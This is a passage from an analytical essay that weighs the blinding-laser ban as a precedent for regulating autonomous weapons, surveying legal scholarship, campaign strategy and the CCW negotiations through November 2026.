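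The December date comes from the Official Journal, which published the European Parliament's *Resolution on anti-personal mines and laser weapons* (1995) on 4 December. The procedural record shows that members had adopted it on 16 November. Doswald-Beck quotes almost the same words from the November resolution, which also welcomed the agreement on Protocol IV. Human Rights Watch quotes the resolution as urging governments to ratify the protocol. States had adopted the protocol a month before the resolution, so the resolution could not have influenced its adoption.

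The European Parliament also adopted a resolution called *Anti-personnel mines* (1995) on 29 June, according to its record. Doswald-Beck says that it called for a CCW protocol "banning blinding laser weapons". She points to two relevant paragraphs of its preamble but doesn't quote them, so it is unclear from her account whether the resolution used the language of the Martens Clause. Parliament supported a ban before Vienna, but the Martens wording is documented only afterwards. The 2015 report appears to have merged the two resolutions.

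The mistake weakens the evidence for the clause, but revulsion at the weapon may still have mattered. Doswald-Beck had no doubt that states adopted the protocol because of concern about "a weapon designed to be aimed at eyesight". The conference's final declaration supports her, because in it states spoke of an "urgent need" to counter a "silent and invisible threat to human sight". Yves Sandoz, an ICRC director, called the result a victory of civilisation over barbarity.

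SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called blinding "particularly abhorrent" in a summary of the conference, but it also considered the lasers of limited military use, so there was little military reason to resist a ban. *Making the Case* goes too far in saying that the Martens Clause "heavily influenced" the debates before the ban. Its claim that a shared horror of blinding helped produce the ban is better supported.

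### An injury and a missing decision

People objected to blinding lasers because of what they do to the eye, whereas they would object to autonomous weapons because no person decides that a particular human being should die. Human Rights Watch acknowledges this difference but replies that both concerns are about "the effects of the weapons on individual victims", which range from an inhumane injury to a violation of dignity.

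That reply still leaves a difference between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Suppose two soldiers die from identical missiles, one aimed by an operator and the other by a program. They suffer the same wounds, and neither need know how the missile chose its target. The program's victim suffered an additional effect only if the way a decision is made can violate a person's dignity even when it changes nothing that the person experiences. Many people accept that it can, but the laser ban doesn't support this view, because the negotiators in Vienna could object to burned retinas without believing anything so abstract.

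Human Rights Watch could have made a better reply from Protocol IV itself, which forbids weapons designed to blind but tolerates the same injury when a rangefinder causes it incidentally. The 1988 United States memorandum had criticised this kind of distinction. Under the proposed rule, soldiers riding on a tank could lawfully be blinded by a laser aimed at the tank, but nobody could aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. States accepted the distinction anyway, so they were willing to consider the intention behind an injury as well as the injury itself. This brings the cases against blinding lasers and autonomous weapons closer, though the 1995 objection was to a cruel human purpose, and the objection to autonomous weapons is that no human makes the final choice.

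Human Rights Watch takes the principle of humanity to require both compassion and the ability to protect. The second requirement has less to do with the Martens Clause, because whether a machine can protect civilians depends on how well it tells them from soldiers, which the duty of distinction already covers. If machines became better at this than frightened or angry soldiers, that part of the argument would favour using them. In 2016 Human Rights Watch quoted experts who doubted that artificial intelligence would "ever work well enough", a doubt that carries less weight after ten years of rapid progress. The objection from dignity does not depend on such forecasts. Christof Heyns called the moral acceptability of the weapons "an overriding consideration", whatever their technical competence, and the Holy See said in 2015 that it was immoral to use a weapon whose behaviour people could not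 completely control.

### Whether it is better to be dead than blind

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, thinks the laser ban shows the danger of making law from revulsion. He wrote *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* for Just Security after news that the US Navy had put a laser on the USS Ponce for use against aircraft and small boats. He noted that the law allows a ship's crew to kill enemy sailors with a laser, as long as they respect the other rules of war, but prohibits a laser designed to blind them. Dunlap took this to mean that the law treats blinding as worse than death.

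American military lawyers had used a similar comparison in 1988 to defend blinding as lawful. Their memorandum, by W. Hays Parks, compared lasers with the shell fragments, bullets, mines and gas that had blinded soldiers in earlier wars. Those weapons also frequently killed, so the lawyers considered a laser injury more humane. They added that the US government's disability tables ranked blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities.

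The ICRC answered that blindness causes exceptionally severe disability. It estimated that sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of sensory stimulation, and said that losing it leaves a person almost totally dependent on others and often severely depressed. It added that 60 per cent of war casualties survive and recover fully, while the victims of a blinding laser would not recover at all. Dunlap found this account insulting to blind people who work and live happily, and pointed to advances in treatment. His objection to the language is fair, since the ICRC described blind people as "virtually unable to work".

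Dunlap's comparison works only if the laser replaces a weapon that would have killed, so the ICRC does not need to show that blindness is worse than death. If most casualties of ordinary weapons survive, a soldier hit by a laser may lose his sight instead of suffering a wound from which he would have recovered. Armies also might not spare the people they blinded, as Human Rights Watch warned in 1995.

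The laws of war contain other rules of the kind he finds illogical. They let a soldier shoot an enemy dead but not poison the bullet. Carnahan explains that the bullet has usually put its victim out of action already, so poison adds suffering without any advantage. A blinding laser is harder to fit under this rule, because the blindness itself puts the victim out of action. American lawyers therefore had a respectable argument that existing law allowed it.

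In a second article, *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, published by Just Security, Dunlap argues that bans on particular technologies fix in law the science and emotions of the time they are written. He prefers rules about weapons' effects. In the Gulf War of 1991, he writes, the law forbade American forces to use tear gas in combat, so they cleared trenches by using tanks fitted with ploughs to bury Iraqi soldiers alive. He feared that emotion would also drive the talks on autonomous weapons, and called Human Rights Watch's campaign "uncharacteristically ill-reasoned".

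His warning applies to a ban based on predictions about what machines cannot do, since those predictions can go out of date. It is a weaker reply to people who would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it never made a mistake.

### The argument after 2015 and the polls

Human Rights Watch came to rely more heavily on the clause. In 2016 it argued that the clause's plain language makes humanity and public conscience independent legal standards, and it kept as a fallback the reading that they only guide the interpretation of other law. In 2018 it devoted a report to the clause, *Heed the Call*, which argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate it and that states should ban them. The claim that these weapons would violate the clause is about existing law, and the laser precedent supports it less well than it supports the case for a new treaty.

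In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch sets out the main legal criticism, which is that the clause is only "a failsafe mechanism" for gaps in the law. Critics say such gaps are rare because distinction, proportionality and the other general rules apply to every weapon. They say the chance is "exceptionally low" that an autonomous weapon could satisfy all those rules and still violate the clause. Human Rights Watch replies that no specific law covers these weapons and that general rules cover them only in part.

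The reply succeeds only if the general rules leave out something important. Using a machine that cannot recognise civilians already breaches the duty of distinction, so the Martens Clause adds little in that case. The clause matters most for a machine whose use complies with every other rule. The case for a ban then depends almost entirely on whether killing without a human decision is wrong in itself. A court would have to find the answer in "humanity" or "public conscience", and Human Rights Watch concedes that "public conscience" has no settled definition.

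Opinion surveys are one way to give the Martens Clause content. A 2013 survey of Americans found that 68 per cent of those with a view opposed the move towards fully autonomous weapons, 48 per cent strongly. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 per cent were opposed. In a 2015 international survey, 56 per cent of respondents opposed developing and using the weapons. Of all respondents, 34 per cent gave as their first reason that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, which is the most direct support for the argument from dignity.

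This is better evidence of public opinion than Human Rights Watch offers for blinding lasers, where it relies on speeches, campaign material and the misdated resolution. But it is not strong enough to establish what the world's conscience dictates. The 2015 survey had 1,002 respondents from 54 countries, an average of fewer than 19 per country, and 44 per cent of them did not express opposition. The American figure of 68 per cent excludes everyone without a view. Campaigners and the public can also disagree. Dunlap observed that many activists detested armed drones while American voters strongly supported them. The opposition among soldiers may be the most useful finding for a campaign that has to persuade defence ministries, but it dates from 2013, when the weapons were still hypothetical to most respondents.

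## Whether autonomous weapons are enough like blinding lasers

Rebecca Crootof replied that the laser ban was the wrong model in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, published on 24 November 2015, fifteen days after Human Rights Watch released its report. She agreed that the ban was by far the most successful one on a new type of weapon. But she thought it had succeeded because of particular traits of blinding lasers, few of which she found in autonomous weapons.

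### Twelve conditions for a successful ban

Crootof, a legal scholar, compared past weapons bans and found eight characteristics that the successful ones shared. Sean Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) surveyed thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear arms, to see what makes states willing to accept limits. Crootof then combined the two studies into twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. She did not assess lasers against all twelve, so the answers in italics rest on other evidence.

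| Condition that favours a ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly: perhaps effective, but not uniquely so | No: uniquely effective where people could not survive or react in time |
| Other means can achieve a similar military aim | Yes: dazzlers often can | No, at least in those situations |
| The weapon is not novel and its effects are well understood | Yes: the effects were predictable and limited | No: no other weapon acts so independently |
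| States have regulated it or similar weapons before | *No: Argentina said no treaty covered lasers* | No |
| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Yes | No |
| No state's armed forces have integrated it | Yes | No: some already use it |
| It causes superfluous injury | Probably, since dazzlers are available | Not necessarily |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | *No: the ICRC accepted that it was not* | No |
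| It is notorious enough to provoke activism | Yes | Yes |
| States are sufficiently committed | *Yes, once the United States changed its policy* | No: most states developing it are uninterested or opposed |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No: states disagree about what "fully" autonomous means |
| Others can identify violations | *Probably: the injury is evidence* | No: autonomy is hard to see |

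Crootof thinks civil society activism is the only one of her conditions that favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She considers the others irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable, and compares autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines, which states failed to ban. Like Dunlap, she finds it bizarre that an army may kill with a laser but not blind with one, though she thinks her conditions explain how states came to agree on this rule.

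Whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends on the definition. Crootof counts any weapon that can select and engage targets independently, and armies already had some of those in 2015. Human Rights Watch counts only weapons without meaningful human control, which makes a ban look preemptive but leaves the ban's scope less clear.

Crootof did want states to regulate autonomous weapons. She worried that hackers might take them over, that nobody would be criminally responsible for what the weapons did, and that governments would find it politically easier to go to war. She thought states might agree to regulate the weapons even if they would not ban them, as they had with nuclear weapons. Ideally, states would negotiate a new framework convention, with protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. Failing that, she supported Human Rights Watch's request for a formal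 expert group in the CCW, preferably with members from industry and civil society as well as governments.

### Why blinding lasers were easy to give up

Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, considers effectiveness probably the most important factor in whether states accept limits on a weapon. Wind and gravity do not deflect a laser beam, which is an advantage, but the beam travels in a straight line, so a soldier can hit only what he could also shoot at with other direct-fire weapons. States could therefore give up blinding lasers and still reach the same targets. Watts also attributes the ban's acceptance to the lack of any treatment for the injury and to wording that still allowed rangefinders and target designators.

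He contrasts lasers with incendiary weapons. A flamethrower can reach around corners into bunkers and caves, which few other weapons can do. Burns cause terrible suffering and many governments wanted a ban, but the 1980 CCW protocol only restricts using incendiaries near civilians, so armies may still use them against soldiers.

States have been especially reluctant to restrict new ways of delivering weapons. In 1899 they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, but only for five years. France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the 1907 renewal, which did little to restrain bombing in later wars. Crootof describes autonomous weapons as primarily delivery systems, so Watts's history suggests states will treat them more like aircraft than like blinding lasers. A drone that can keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio link, for instance, can reach targets that a remotely piloted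 drone cannot.

### Needing a ban and accepting one

Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons could revolutionise warfare and that this made a ban "even more pressing". Crootof objected that the report never considered how this difference from blinding lasers would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. The features that make autonomous weapons dangerous also make them attractive to armies, though this does not reduce the need for a ban. Watts observes that even the prospect of human annihilation has not persuaded nuclear states to accept specific limits on nuclear weapons under the laws of war.

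Governments might still all prefer a ban if each feared that an arms race would leave it worse off, as Human Rights Watch believes happened with blinding lasers. But a government would accept a ban only if it could tell whether its rivals were complying, which would be very hard with autonomous weapons.

Crootof's list is not a reliable forecasting tool either. Twelve conditions are too many to draw from so few bans, and some of them overlap. For example, a weapon that other weapons can replace is unlikely to be uniquely effective. Another condition, the commitment of states, is close to the outcome the list is meant to predict. The evidence on novelty is also mixed. Crootof treats it as an obstacle to a ban, but Watts found that states were surprisingly willing to restrict aerial bombing, chemical weapons and biological weapons early on. They resisted early limits on submarines, nuclear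 weapons and blinding lasers.

Before the campaign to ban landmines, armies regarded them as lawful, effective and indispensable, according to the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (*How (not) to stop the killer robots*, 2020). Landmines were also in service all over the world. Anyone judging by effectiveness and deployment would have expected a ban to fail, but states signed one in 1997, after campaigners had published studies disputing the military value of mines. Watts writes that widely deployed weapons resist prohibition but are "by no means prohibition proof".

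But China, India and Russia took no part in those negotiations, and the United States tried to weaken the treaty. In March 2026 ThePrint reported that some European countries had recently left it because of threats from Russia. The landmine case therefore suggests that the conditions are poor predictors of whether a treaty will exist, but rather better predictors of whether the main military powers will join and stay.

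### A campaign modelled on earlier campaigns

Rosert and Sauer ask whether the campaign's strategy suits the weapon. They are not hostile to the campaign, and Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which warned about these weapons before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots existed. Rosert and Sauer compare autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and landmines on three groups of factors: how campaigners describe the issue, which people and governments they win over, and in which institution they seek a treaty.

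Rosert and Sauer think the campaign's main weakness is how it describes the issue. Earlier campaigners could say that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians, and people understood. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, and from the outside they may look just like remotely operated ones. Like Wallach, Rosert and Sauer see autonomy as a feature of many weapons, so campaigners have no single recognisable object to stigmatise. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it sounds like science fiction and helps opponents argue that a treaty is premature. Blinding lasers had the same problem in the 1970s, when they seemed less urgent than napalm, which was already burning people.

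Rosert and Sauer also think campaigners rely too much on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Better technology might make that claim obsolete.

In May 2020 the campaign against autonomous weapons had 160 member organisations in 66 countries and influential supporters, including the UN Secretary-General. But only 30 CCW parties then supported a ban, and no government had taken the lead, as Sweden and France had on lasers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Blinding lasers were banned after a less concerted campaign, in which the ICRC relied more on expert advice than on public shaming. Activism, the one condition in Crootof's list that favours a ban on autonomous weapons, may therefore matter less than the interests of the main military powers.

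The third difficulty is the negotiating forum. States negotiated the landmine ban outside the CCW, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote and gave full voting rights only to governments that wanted a ban. Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to do the same for autonomous weapons, because too few states supported the move.

They recommend three changes:

- arguing mainly from human dignity;
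- asking for a duty to keep meaningful human control, in place of a ban on a category of weapons;
- staying in the CCW but pressing for majority votes, since the convention does not strictly require consensus.

These are reasonable suggestions, but three cases are too few to show which factors matter most. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank the factors or identify a combination that is enough for success.

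The campaign was already moving toward the second suggestion. Docherty (2020) explains that a paper the campaign circulated in November 2019 combined prohibitions with positive duties. Rosert and Sauer welcomed the paper.

Campaigners at first disagreed with Rosert and Sauer about institutions. Human Rights Watch (2022) thought the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty because its members had no common purpose, needed consensus, faced no deadlines and might exclude some participants. But by August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, was promoting a route inside the convention that needs only a majority. Under Article 8, a state can propose a protocol, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. This is close to the reform Rosert and Sauer wanted, although a majority might not be enough to adopt a treaty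 at the conference.

### The talks from 2016 to November 2026

At their 2016 review conference, CCW states agreed to set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017. For years its only task was to discuss the subject and report back. In 2023 states asked it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, known as the rolling text, from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

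The UN General Assembly also held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, with officials from 96 countries attending, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). By the end of October 2026, 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. No single state can veto such resolutions, but they do not create a treaty.

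The expert group finished early on 5 September 2026. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group's final report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

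Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts to the text. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to the laws of war, while earlier drafts referred to international law in general. Without a rule on development, states would find it harder to stop a weapon before it exists, though Protocol IV has no such rule either.

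The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through it, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Magnus Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority also backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Delegates then weakened the proposal over two days. By Thursday evening they had bracketed all its operative parts, and some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain what that meant.

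At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both phrases were gone, and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

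Løvold favours a treaty. The talks he describes were held behind closed doors, so his account of who objected to what relies partly on what delegates told him. He holds both the United States and Russia responsible, but the final objections he describes in detail are Russian. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent.

An official at Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, was more positive. He confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", but he expected states to establish over the next two years which weapons they can forbid and which they can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

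These events support Crootof's main prediction, that states developing the weapons would resist a ban. If anything, she was too hopeful, since she thought states might accept regulation, and in 2026 Russia and the United States opposed committing to binding rules of any kind. The evidence on Rosert and Sauer's advice is less clear. The campaign had adopted part of it and won over many more governments, but a small minority still decided the outcome under the consensus rule. Majority voting, which might have changed that outcome, has not been tried.

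The laser talks also looked blocked in January 1995, until the United States dropped its opposition, so countries that object in the CCW can change their position. But the United States seems to have had little use for the weapon it gave up. The opponents in 2026 include several large arms producers, and autonomy offers their forces much more than blinding did.

### What remains of "preemptive"

Human Rights Watch said in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, but that was already debatable. Rosert and Sauer count the Harpy, a loitering munition then in service, as fully autonomous because it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. They add that some short-range defence systems had engaged targets without AI for decades.

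By September 2026 Human Rights Watch itself referred to "growing reports" that armies were deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Stop Killer Robots said in November that such technology was in use, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase covers more than autonomous weapons, since it includes programs that recommend targets to an officer but do not attack anything. It is still hard to establish how often machines attack without human control. The manufacturer disputed the UN panel's account of the 2020 Libyan case, for instance.

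A ban on every weapon that selects and engages its own targets would therefore come too late to be preemptive. But states could still act before the most worrying systems, such as those that identify people by heat or weight and attack them, become common.

Human Rights Watch no longer seeks one preemptive ban on the whole class. The treaty it proposed in 2020 would ban some systems and regulate the rest. It still sometimes uses the old slogan. Its May 2025 news release has "ban" in the headline, but the text refers to efforts to "prohibit and regulate" the weapons.

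Docherty took the same position on 1 September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). She told the expert group that its draft, with a "structure of prohibitions and regulations", was a valuable framework. She wanted the prohibitions to extend to systems that target people, but said this could wait for negotiations. A treaty that combines prohibitions and regulations is consistent with Watts's finding that states accept limits on the use of widely deployed weapons more readily than bans on them.

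The laser precedent has become less prominent in Human Rights Watch's case. The organisation still cited Protocol IV in 2020 as an example of a preemptive ban, but neither Docherty's statement of September 2026 nor the organisation's article on the end of the expert talks a few days later mentions it. The ICRC still uses the precedent. In a paper calling for early action on autonomous weapons, it credits the protocol with prohibiting blinding lasers "before their use became widespread" (ICRC 2026). That standard is easier to meet than a ban before any use, and states could still meet it for some autonomous weapons.
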